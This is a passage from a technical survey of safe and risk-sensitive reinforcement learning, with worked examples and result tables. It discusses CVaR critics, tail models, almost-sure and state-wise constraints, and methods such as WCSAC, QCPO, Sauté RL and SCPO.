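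Suppose M = 4, so the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the highest estimate for the current state is 10. The agent takes a step that costs 1 and reaches a state whose four estimates are 0, 1, 6 and 15. Without discounting, the targets are 1, 2, 7 and 16. Three of the four are below 10, so the slope is 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125, and with a step size of 1 the estimate rises to 10.125. A target of 1,600 instead of 16 would have moved it by the same amount. This makes training stable, but the estimate needs many updates to reflect how severe a disaster is.

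Keswani and colleagues use a common variant, the quantile Huber loss, which replaces the sharp corner at zero with a parabola. This smoothing also shifts the minimum. For example, if a cost is 1 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the true 0.9-quantile is 0, but the minimum is at 0.32 when the parabola extends one unit to each side of zero.

The critic's training targets contain its own estimates for the next state, so errors in those estimates spread to earlier states. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, reduce this bias with targets that add up several observed costs before using an estimate. Adding more observed costs reduces bias but increases noise, so the method averages over targets of many lengths. The full method, which also includes a new way of handling several constraints at once, had 1.78 times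 fewer violations than the second-best methods on navigation tasks.

### From quantiles to CVaR

CVaR is the average of the quantiles above level 1 − α. With 20 equally spaced quantiles and α = 0.1, it is the average of the top two.

A fixed set of quantile levels can miss rare events. With 20 midpoints, the highest level is 0.975. On the delivery robot's fast route, 1% of episodes cost 150, and the 0.975-quantile is 0. Even a perfectly trained critic would give a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.05, when the true value is 30. It would need more than 50 quantiles for any of them to reflect the cost of the collision.

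Keswani and colleagues use an implicit quantile network, which takes the level p as an input and can return any quantile. They draw 32 random levels between 1 − α and 1 and average the quantiles the network returns. At α = 0.05, each draw has a one-in-five chance of landing above 0.99. On the fast route, a perfect network's estimate would therefore average 30, with a standard deviation of about 11 from the random draws alone.

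### A normal distribution

Yang and colleagues avoid quantiles by assuming that the remaining cost has a normal distribution. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), trains one network to predict the mean μ and another to predict the variance σ². The CVaR is then

CVaR(Z) = μ + σ φ(z) / α

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and φ is the standard normal density. The factor φ(z)/α depends only on α.

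For the fast route, μ is 1.5 and σ is about 14.9:

| α | Factor φ(z)/α | CVaR under the normal model | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 27.7 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 32.3 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 41.3 | 150 |

The normal model overestimates the risk at moderate α and badly underestimates it at small α. To be safe for every distribution, the factor would have to be √((1 − α)/α), which is 9.95 at α = 0.01 and gives exactly 150 here.

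Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a navigation task with a limit of 15, using three training runs per method and 100 test episodes per run:

| Method | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Lagrange multiplier on expected cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
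| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a Lagrange multiplier met its average cost limit, but almost all of its cost came from the worst 10% of episodes. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 kept the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes below 15, and it earned a negative reward. The comparison is hard to interpret because WCSAC at α = 0.9 also had a much shorter tail than the Lagrange-multiplier agent, and a higher reward, even though a CVaR limit at α = 0.9 is nearly the same as a limit on the mean. Each method had three runs, so chance differences between runs could account for part of that gap.

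### A Weibull tail

Jung and colleagues object that a normal distribution fixes how fast the tail shrinks. Their method, Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), learns quantiles by regression and fits a Weibull distribution to the highest ones:

P(Z > x) = exp(−(x/β)ᵏ)

Two networks predict the scale β and the shape k for each state. The tail shrinks about as fast as a normal distribution's at k = 2, is exponential at k = 1, and is heavier than exponential when k is below 1.

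QCPO needs the fitted tail for its policy gradient. A quantile is not an expected sum of costs, so the ordinary policy gradient does not apply to it. Jung and colleagues show that a quantile q nevertheless satisfies an approximate recursion:

q(s) ≈ E[ w (c + γ q(s′)) ]

The weight w is large for next states from which the episode's cost is likely to be very close to q(s), and computing it requires the probability density in the tail. The recursion expresses the quantile as an expected sum of the actual cost and a correction at each step, and the usual gradient applies to this sum.

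They compared three methods on three navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. A robot has 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it can, and touching a wrong button, a hazard or a moving obstacle costs 1. The threshold is 15 and the target violation probabilities are 10% and 20%:

| Method | What it keeps at or below 15 | Fixed goals (SimpleButtonEnv) | Random goals (DynamicEnv) | Random goals, moving obstacles (GremlinEnv) |
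|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | Mean | about 35% | about 35% | about 35% |
| WCSAC, normal model | CVaR | at or below both targets | missed | missed |
| QCPO, Weibull tail | Quantile | close to 10% and 20% | close to 10% and 20% | close to 10% and 20% |

WCSAC's failures are surprising because a CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint it failed to meet. Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to modeling cost with a normal distribution. This is plausible, but WCSAC and QCPO also use different learning algorithms, so the tail model may not explain the whole difference in their results. On the task where both methods met the targets, QCPO earned more reward because it used all of the permitted risk.

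QCPO's derivation assumes deterministic transitions. Random goals in two of the tasks violate this assumption, but QCPO still met its targets there. However, targets of 10% and 20% are mild. In a batch of 100 episodes, ten or twenty lie beyond the quantile, so the method hardly has to extrapolate.

### Fitting only the extremes

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, addresses outcomes beyond most of the data. Its central theorem here, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, says that for a wide class of distributions the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

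P(C − u > y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/m)^(−1/ξ)

The scale m sets the size of typical excesses, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail shrinks like a power of y, as it does for many insurance losses. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the cost has a maximum.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit this distribution at every policy update. One way to do it uses the mean Y and variance S² of the observed excesses:

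ξ = (S² − Y²)/(2S²) and m = Y(S² + Y²)/(2S²)

With r = P(C > u)/α, the CVaR is then approximately

u + m/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 episodes cost more than u = 20, and their excesses have a mean of 10 and a variance of 150. Then ξ = 50/300 ≈ 0.17 and m ≈ 8.3. At α = 0.05, r is 1 and the formula gives a CVaR of 30, the average cost of the 50 episodes. At α = 0.0001, r is 500 and the CVaR is about 139, although 1,000 episodes would usually contain no outcome that rare.

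However, the extrapolation is sensitive to errors in ξ. With 50 excesses, even the best standard estimator of ξ has a standard error of about 0.17. If the mean excess stays at 10, raising ξ from 0 to 0.33 raises the CVaR from 92 to about 238.

If the threshold u is too low, the theorem's approximation is poor, and if it is too high, there are too few excesses to fit. Davar and colleagues test 20 candidate thresholds between the 79% and 98% quantiles for goodness of fit, and use the plain sample average if none passes.

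Their first experiment was an ideal case in which costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly. At α = 0.002, each batch of 2,000 episodes had only four in the tail. The fitted tail led to the best policy faster than the sample average did, and the advantage grew with ξ. In the second experiment, the agent chose what share of one kind of risk to hedge when selling a stock option, with α = 0.001. The fitted tail again gave smaller errors, especially with 1,000 simulated price paths instead of 10,000, but neither method settled exactly on the best share. The policy in each experiment had a single parameter. The method estimates the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, so it is impractical for a neural network.

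*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) builds the generalized Pareto tail into the critic, with a separate ξ and m for each state and action. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead fits one tail to the total costs of episodes. It requires the mean cost plus a chosen quantile of the fitted excess to stay within the limit. This amounts to Constrained Policy Optimization with a budget that shrinks as the tail grows. The algorithm also replays experiences more often if their reward or cost is unusually high.

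Gao and colleagues set the threshold u at the mean cost, far below the range that Davar and colleagues consider. The theorem provides little information about excesses over the mean, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together. They also enlarge the sample by reusing old episodes, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This correction preserves the mean but distorts the tail. For example, if an old episode had a cost of 10 and a ratio of 2, the fit includes a cost of 20 that never occurred.

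In six runs on each of eight simulated driving and running tasks, their agents brought the average cost below the limit of 25 and kept it there. They earned rewards similar to those of Constrained Policy Optimization. WCSAC exceeded the limit on two of the tasks. Ten samples were enough for the fit on one task, but another task needed more than 20. The method added about half an hour to a training run of eleven and a half hours.

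Gao and colleagues describe the result as zero constraint violations, but both their theorem and their training curves concern the average cost. They also compare methods by reward divided by violation rate, the share of episodes above the limit, and their method scored highest in seven of the eight tasks. The paper gives only normalized scores, so the violation rates are unknown.

Keswani and colleagues use the same family of distributions in a proof. They show that if the tail beyond the VaR is generalized Pareto with ξ between 0 and 1, the cost of a policy that meets CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ exceeds ℓ with probability at most α(1 − ξ)^(1/ξ). This bound is 0.25α at ξ = 0.5 and about 0.37α for an exponential tail. For these tails, a CVaR limit is roughly three to four times as strict as the chance constraint with the same α.

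### Quantiles without a tail model

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, by Keswani and colleagues, assumes no particular shape for the tail. It also updates the Lagrange multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs. WCSAC uses the critic's estimate of CVaR instead, so if the critic underestimates the risk, the penalty stays too low and nothing corrects it.

On all ten standard tasks, with five runs each, their method kept the mean cost below the limit of 25. It had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including one tie. On a four-legged running task, it earned a reward of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC. On PointGoal1, it earned a reward of 11.0 at a cost of 16.9, while WCSAC earned 5.5 at a cost of 3.2. In a driving simulator, every method exceeded a much stricter limit of 0.1.

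These results are weak evidence about tails because the tests used α = 0.5, which makes the "tail" the worse half of episodes, and the paper reports only mean costs. The version of WCSAC tested here also used learned quantiles instead of the normal model, with the same α, so the differences must come from something else, such as the multiplier or the random noise that Keswani and colleagues add when training their reward critics.

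### From critic error to risk error

Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most e/√α, where e is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1.

The average squared error over all levels is e². In the worst case, all the error is in the top fraction α of levels, where the average squared error is e²/α. The error in CVaR is the average error over those levels, so it is at most the square root of e²/α, which is e/√α. The factor 1/√α is about 1.4 at α = 0.5, 10 at α = 0.01, and 100 at α = 0.0001.

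The error in CVaR can equal the bound, as it does on the fast route. A critic that predicts zero cost there is right at 99% of quantile levels and too low by 150 at the other 1%, so its root-mean-square error is e = √(0.01 × 150²) = 15. At α = 0.01, it underestimates CVaR by 150, which is ten times e.

A designer who knew e could allow for it by training with a limit of ℓ − e/√α. With ℓ = 25 and e = 2, this limit is 22.2 at α = 0.5 but 5 at α = 0.01. Keswani and colleagues leave out this margin because their critic's training loss quickly becomes small. But the loss compares the critic with observed costs and its own predictions, not with the true distribution. If no training episode contains a collision, a critic that predicts zero everywhere has a loss of zero.

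### Outcomes missing from the data

None of these methods can learn about collisions from trips that contain none. A fitted tail only extends a pattern from bad outcomes to worse ones of the same kind, so measurements of mild and severe wear can help estimate extreme wear but not the risk of hitting a forklift.

Even within one kind of harm, the data may not determine the pattern. The four distributions below have the same 90% and 95% quantiles:

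| Tail model | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 14 | 21.5 | 29.9 |
| Weibull | 10 | 14 | 24.3 | 40.7 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.3 | 10 | 14 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 30.9 | 96.9 |

These models would be hard to tell apart using data from a hundred episodes, yet their 99.9% quantiles differ by a factor of three. Gao and colleagues found that the generalized Pareto distribution fits their training data better than the normal distribution. They measured fit by the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, which is insensitive to the far tail because both are close to 1 there.

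### Randomness and ignorance

The spread of a distributional critic's prediction represents randomness in the world and in the policy, not uncertainty from having too little data. Suppose one critic has learned from 10,000 fast trips with 100 collisions and another from 100 such trips with one collision. Both estimate a collision probability of 1% and a CVaR of 30 at α = 0.05. Their predicted distributions are identical, but the standard error of the CVaR is about 3 for the first critic and about 30 for the second.

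The distinction matters because more data reduces ignorance but not the randomness of the fast route, which only a different policy can avoid. In a state unlike any in its training data, a network still outputs a cost distribution, which may be narrow and concentrated at low cost.

McCarthy and colleagues guide exploration using disagreement among several critics, which is one sign of the agent's uncertainty. Keswani and colleagues also train several critics for reward, but only one for cost, so they cannot measure uncertainty about cost this way. *SHAPO*, a method for safe exploration, instead treats the policy's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters as a sign of uncertainty. It computes each update at slightly altered parameters, which gives rare unsafe actions more influence.

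Disagreement between critics is an imperfect signal because critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If no training episode contains a forklift, they may all predict that the loading yard is safe. Correcting this error requires episodes with forklifts, which a simulator can generate.

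## Limits on total cost that must hold in every episode

A delivery robot whose battery holds 50 units of charge cannot use 51, even once in a million trips. An almost-sure constraint expresses this kind of limit. It requires the cumulative cost C to stay within the cost limit ℓ with probability one:

P(C ≤ ℓ) = 1

If only finitely many episodes are possible, every one of them must meet the limit. An anytime constraint applies the same requirement to the running total after each step k:

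P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ ℓ for every k) = 1

If costs are never negative, the almost-sure and anytime constraints are the same, because the running total never falls and its highest value is the final total, C. They differ if some costs are negative, which is how McMahan and Zhu represent refuelling. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station, where it can take on 30. The final total is 30 litres, which meets the almost-sure constraint. But the running total reaches 60, so the car would run out of fuel on the way, and the anytime constraint rules the trip out. McMahan and Zhu also allow a different limit at each step. The almost-sure constraint is the case in which only the limit at the last step matters.

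### Zero and one in a million

Even with a tiny δ, a chance constraint can permit very different behaviour from an almost-sure limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left, which earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With an almost-sure limit of 5 on damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.000001, the agent can do the same in almost every episode and go left a billion times in the remaining one in a million. This raises its average reward from 5 to about 1,005.

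An almost-sure constraint depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. With ℓ = 10, the delivery robot can never take the fast route, even if only one trip in a billion ends in a collision. McMahan and Zhu prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal. If a random policy satisfies the constraint, every action it might take is safe, so the agent can take the best of them. The policy must still depend on the cost so far, and planning can be computationally hard.

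### An infinite penalty for exceeding the limit

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that any standard algorithm can train on. It changes the environment in two ways.

The first change is to use the budget-augmented state, with the unspent part of the limit written as z. It starts at ℓ, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ

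Dividing by γ expresses the remainder in terms of next-step costs. With ℓ = 10, γ = 0.9 and a first cost of 4.6, the agent has 5.4 left. A cost at the next step counts for only 0.9 of its size, so the agent can incur up to 5.4/0.9 = 6 at that step. The update is the same at every step, and the discounted total stays within ℓ exactly when z never becomes negative.

The second change replaces the reward with minus infinity whenever z is negative. A policy with any chance of exceeding the limit then has an expected reward of minus infinity. Any policy with a finite expected reward therefore meets the limit with probability one, and the best such policy solves the original problem.

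Since training cannot use an infinite penalty, Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n for each step with negative z. They prove that for every finite n, the Bellman equation holds and some optimal policy depends only on the state and z. As n grows, the optimal value converges to the value under the infinite penalty. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously. The theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policy for a given n meets the limit.

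Suppose the fast route earns 3 more than the slow one, and a collision incurs the penalty n for one step. With a 1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty is 0.01n, so the agent takes the fast route unless n is above 300. If the chance is 0.01%, n must be above 30,000. The required penalty therefore depends on the probability of the rarest failure the designer wants to exclude, and that probability is usually unknown.

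As under a chance constraint, the agent has no reason to be careful after a violation, because z then stays below zero and the agent receives the penalty n at every step whatever it does. In effect, the method applies a fixed penalty per step after a violation, so earlier violations incur a larger total penalty. It behaves more like a chance constraint with a fixed Lagrange multiplier than like an almost-sure constraint.

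### How well the finite penalty works

The main tests used five training runs per method and 100 episodes per trained policy. Sootla and colleagues modified three standard algorithms, and on a pendulum swing-up task with a cost limit of 30, none of the resulting policies exceeded the limit in any episode. Methods that limit the expected cost exceeded it in some episodes. For each modified algorithm, 500 episodes without a violation are consistent with an average violation probability of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

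They also measured costs during training on two harder tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid a region, and in the other task a small robot drives to a goal near a hazard. All the methods below build on the same trust-region algorithm. The table gives the mean cost, the 99% quantile of cost and the average reward:

| Method | Reacher, limit 10 | Driving to a goal, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2; 19.4; −60.9 | 16.2; 55.1; 2.89 |
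| Constrained Policy Optimization | 10.0; 13.2; −60.9 | 17.9; 58.0; 2.93 |
| Lagrange multiplier on expected cost | 6.4; 14.9; −61.2 | 19.2; 55.1; 2.96 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 7.8; 17.4; −60.9 | 0.9; 33.0; 2.90 |
| Sauté | 4.5; 9.1; −61.4 | 0.2; 0; 2.77 |

Sauté had the shortest tail on both tasks and gave up little reward. On the driving task, the unconstrained agent's mean cost was already within the limit, so expected-cost methods had nothing to correct and comparing Sauté with them tells us little. The CVaR method is a more informative comparison, and its 99% quantile was still well above 20.

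Sauté did not satisfy the limit almost surely on the driving task either. At most 1% of episodes had any cost, but the mean over all episodes was 0.19, so the average cost of those episodes must have been at least 19. Sootla and colleagues confirm that a few test episodes exceeded the limit.

The penalty n made a modest difference when Sootla and colleagues balanced a double pendulum with a cost limit of 40. For every n tested from 0 to 100,000, the 95% quantile of cost was between 39.4 and 39.7. Even n = 0 had an effect, because an agent that broke the limit earned nothing for the rest of the episode. Raising n to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but values of 10,000 and above produced new ones, which they attribute to numerical problems. This is a drawback, because excluding very rare failures may require penalties that large.

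On the same task, removing z from the state made the agent stay further below the cost limit and get less reward. On the pendulum swing-up, removing z mattered little. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the agent had accumulated about the same cost by any given time.

Because ℓ enters only as the starting value of z, a trained policy can run with a different limit. Policies trained with a limit of 60 performed about as well at limits of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, though a few episodes exceeded the limit. Training with starting limits drawn at random between 5 and 100 improved compliance. CVaR methods that track the running cost start from the threshold ν instead of the limit, so they do not directly allow the limit to be changed after training.

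Sauté does not prevent violations during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a follow-up called Simmer, which varies the limit during training and made exploration safer in experiments. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same update for z in a method that learns from recorded data, and works out which states are still safe for each remaining limit.

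### Ruling out an action after one violation

A penalty mixes safety with reward, so the agent has to learn both from one number. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) separates them by giving the agent, at each step, a reward and a damage signal D, which is 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. In the strictest case, D must never be 1.

The agent learns a barrier function B(s, a) from the damage signal alone. It starts at 0 for every state and action, and after each step the agent updates it:

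B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

If D = 0, the logarithm is 0. If D = 1, it is minus infinity, so B(s, a) becomes minus infinity and stays there, and the agent never takes that action in that state again. If the agent arrives in a state where it has ruled out every action, the last term makes it rule out the action that led there too. The agent can then learn to maximize reward among the remaining actions with any ordinary method.

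One violation is enough to reject an action because the constraint requires the probability of damage to be exactly zero, and an event with probability zero does not happen. If the constraint tolerates some chance of damage, a single violation is only weak evidence against the action. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a sequential test for that case. Suppose the designer tolerates a 10% chance of damage, wants to keep actions with a chance of 5% or less, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting one of them. The test adds log(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.69 to a score after each damaging trial and subtracts about 0.05 after each safe one. It rejects the action when the score reaches log 20 ≈ 3, which takes at least five damaging trials. For an action just above the 10% tolerance, the paper's bound on the average number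 of trials before rejection is about 146. With zero tolerance, the same action would be rejected after about ten trials on average.

The asymmetry also has drawbacks. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of damage takes a million trials on average to cause any, and until then the agent cannot distinguish it from a safe one. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent finds all unsafe actions in a finite expected time if it keeps trying every action it has not ruled out. But their bound is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero transition probability, and an agent that doesn't know this probability cannot tell when it has found every unsafe action. A single false damage signal would also permanently rule out a safe action.

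In the first experiment, 1,000 agents learned to cross a small maze without touching the walls. The number of collisions levelled off with the barrier but kept rising under standard Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. Both kinds of agent reached the goal about equally fast. The standard agents kept colliding because they chose some actions at random, including ones they had already learned were bad.

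A later test used a simulated robot in a five-metre square with an obstacle in the middle. After 20,000 training episodes, the agent with a barrier reached its goal in 100 out of 100 trials and the standard agent in 49. However, the agent with the barrier had already trained for two million episodes to learn that barrier. It also stayed farther from the obstacle, perhaps because the method divides positions and angles into a coarse grid and rules out an action for a whole cell after one collision.

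The method extends to a limit of several units of damage. For each state and action, Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest remaining limit k that makes the action safe:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage possible on the way (1 or 0) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

If a path crosses two icy patches that can each cause one unit of damage, k is 2, however unlikely a slip is. An agent allowed only one more unit of damage must take another path.

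### When no policy can meet the limit

Randomness can make almost-sure constraints impossible to satisfy, which is the main objection to them. Suppose a small drone hovers beside a wall. At each step, the wind moves it by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the drone then returns to its position. One metre from the wall, the chance of a collision is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ per step. The chance is above zero at every distance, so if a collision exceeds the cost limit, hovering anywhere breaks the constraint. Under an infinite penalty, every position then has a value of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer one metre to one centimetre.

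Both methods have this problem. The equivalence proof for Sauté assumes that some policy has a finite expected penalty, but the drone has no such policy. Sootla and colleagues fixed the positions of the hazards in their navigation tasks to avoid "unsolvable problems". A barrier learner would eventually rule out every action. Setting n to a finite value does make the drone keep its distance, but only because this no longer enforces the constraint.

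If the noise is bounded, a safe policy may exist but earn no reward. Suppose gusts never push the drone more than 50 cm. It can hover 50 cm from a wall, but it cannot enter a gap less than a metre wide, even if pushes of more than 30 cm occur only once in a million steps. If its task lies beyond the gap, it waits outside and earns nothing. If the gap is exactly one metre wide, increasing the largest possible push from 50 cm to 50.1 cm reduces the best achievable reward from its full value to zero. McMahan and Zhu prove that arbitrarily small changes in the costs or the limit can cause such jumps.

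The objection is much weaker for resources that the agent's own actions use up in known amounts, such as fuel, money or doses of a drug. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) enforces a hard resource limit by blocking any action that would exceed it. This always works if the agent can do nothing and doing nothing uses none of the resource. The paper treats collisions, unsafe temperatures and low blood sugar separately, because they depend on future random events. Doing nothing may not prevent them, and it isn't always an option, as with a drone in flight.

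One argument for the constraint is that real disturbances have limits, and the normal distribution is only a convenient model. But a bound that covers every conceivable gust would keep the drone on the ground. A tighter bound is useful if the designer estimates how often gusts exceed it. In the normal model, the probability that any gust exceeds 61 cm during a flight of 1,000 steps is about one in a million. A policy that is safe against all gusts up to 61 cm therefore violates the constraint with probability at most about one in a million, so it satisfies a chance constraint.

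Imposing that chance constraint directly is less restrictive. If the drone spends only one step in the gap and the rest in open air, it needs 49 cm on each side instead of 61, because a large gust elsewhere does no harm. But the agent must then estimate a small probability, whereas the bounded version only requires checking the worst case.

For collisions under noise, it is therefore better to fall back to a chance constraint with a small δ. This gives up the absolute guarantee, but no policy could provide one for the drone. If δ is too small, no policy can meet the chance constraint either. The designer can then look for the lowest violation probability that any policy achieves and decide whether the drone should fly at all.

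## Limits that must hold at every step

A car must never hit a pedestrian, however carefully it drives for the rest of the trip. A limit on total cost fits such a rule poorly because the rule applies to each moment separately. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface.

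A state-wise constraint compares the cost of each step, cₜ, with a limit w. It has three versions:

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| In expectation | E[cₜ] ≤ w for every t |
| With high probability | P(cₜ ≤ w for every t) ≥ 1 − δ |
| With certainty | P(cₜ ≤ w for every t) = 1 |

The first version is weak because it limits only the expected cost of each step. Suppose w = 0.1, and each of 1,000 steps independently costs 5 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Every step has an expected cost of 0.05, which is within the limit, yet more than 99.99% of episodes contain a step that costs fifty times w. The second version is a joint chance constraint in which the forbidden states are those with a cost above w. The third version allows no risk, so random disturbances can make it impossible to meet, as they did for the drone beside the wall.

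### How small risks add up

A failure probability of 0.0001 per step seems negligible. But if the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If each step independently carries a 0.0001 probability of failure, the controller has a 97% chance of failing within the hour. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designer would have to hold the risk per step to about 0.0000014, or half that if the controller acted twice as often.

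If the unsafe steps cluster in the same episodes, the probability of a failure in 1,000 steps is lower, and can be as little as 0.01%.

### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall and approaching it at 3 metres per step. At each step, the driver can change the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves at the new speed. The car has not hit anything, so it meets the constraint. But even under full braking it would move 2 metres and then 1 more before stopping, which is 1 metre more than it has. A controller that checks only the present state will detect the problem too late to prevent the crash.

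The controller needs to know which states still allow a safe future. Let h(s) be the amount by which state s breaks the constraint, with negative values for room to spare. For a cost limit, h is c − w, and for the car it is minus the distance to the wall. Let V(s) be the worst future violation under the policy that keeps it lowest. If each action has a single possible outcome, V satisfies

V(s) = max( h(s), min over a of V(s′) )

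This recursion takes the larger of the present and future violations, where the usual Bellman recursion adds present and future costs. For the braking car, with the wall treated as a line that it can cross, the values are:

| | Now | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to wall | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

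V is already 1 at the start, because the car will overshoot by a metre whatever the driver does. Summing h over the first three states would give −1, which looks safe only because the early clearance offsets the overshoot.

The states with V(s) ≤ 0 are those from which some policy can stay safe forever. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) calls them the largest feasible set, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same definition. Braking from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 metres, so the car's feasible set is all states with at least that much distance left.

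A short look-ahead is not enough, because it can miss a later violation. The car with 2 metres left passes a one-step check, since it will be exactly at the wall, but fails a two-step check. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) distinguishes a vehicle's safety at this instant from its safety over a longer horizon, and notes that the safe set shrinks as the horizon grows.

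The recursion comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Some authors measure the safety margin instead of the violation, which swaps the maximum and minimum, as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026). *CrossSafe* (2026) describes the states outside the feasible set as those from which the system will fail under any policy.

The agent can also use V to choose actions when it can no longer avoid a violation. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), an agent inside the feasible set maximizes reward using only actions that keep it there. An agent outside the set minimizes its worst future violation, so the car with 2 metres left brakes as hard as it can.

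Computing V exactly is practical only for small problems. With six state variables and 50 levels for each, a table of V has more than 15 billion entries. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V. Near the edge of the feasible set, a small approximation error can make an unsafe state look safe.

When transitions are random, the recursion can still give a guarantee with certainty by using the worst possible next state, but it gives the wrong answer for the expected highest cost. Suppose the present step has a cost of 2 and the next has a cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The highest cost in the episode is then 2 or 4, with an average of 3. The recursion takes the larger of the present cost, 2, and the expected next cost, also 2, so it returns 2. To get the right answer, the agent has to remember the highest cost so far.

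### State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization

That memory is the basis of State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed for episodes of limited length. The state includes M, the highest cost so far. At each step, the agent incurs a charge only if it sets a new record:

D = max(c − M, 0)

M then rises by D. If the costs are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the charges are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the highest cost, 5. The expected highest cost is therefore an expected sum, and SCPO can limit it with a trust-region update like that of Constrained Policy Optimization:

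E[max cₜ] = E[Σ Dₜ] ≤ w

This single constraint replaces a separate one for each step, and it is stricter than limiting each step's expected cost to w. No step can cost more than the highest cost, so each step's expected cost is also at most w. But keeping each step's expected cost below w does not keep the expected highest cost below w. If a failure costs 1 and happens with probability 0.0001 at each of 1,000 independent steps, the expected cost of each step is 0.0001 but the expected highest cost is 0.095. When every cost is 0 or 1, the expected highest cost is the probability of at least one violation, so SCPO's constraint is a joint chance constraint with δ = w.

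Zhao and colleagues prove that each update keeps the expected highest cost within w, assuming exact estimates. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only in expectation and recommend adding a separate safety monitor to any robot that runs the policy in a safety-critical setting.

Once an episode has reached its highest cost, all later charges are zero, so the cost critic's training data is mostly zeros. The algorithm discards enough of them to balance the data. In a test with a drone, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero.

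The experiments covered 14 navigation tasks. Hazards are areas whose cost increases with how far the robot enters them, and touching a pillar costs 1 per step. The table gives the average cost per episode and then the reward, from two training runs per method:

| Task | No constraint | Constrained Policy Optimization | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.54; 2.58 | 0.29; 2.64 | 0.14; 2.58 |
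| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0.290; 2.61 | 0.234; 2.55 | 0.004; 2.59 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48; 2.61 | 0.57; 2.64 | 0.26; 2.42 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.19; 2.62 | 0.13; 2.61 | 0.03; 2.59 |

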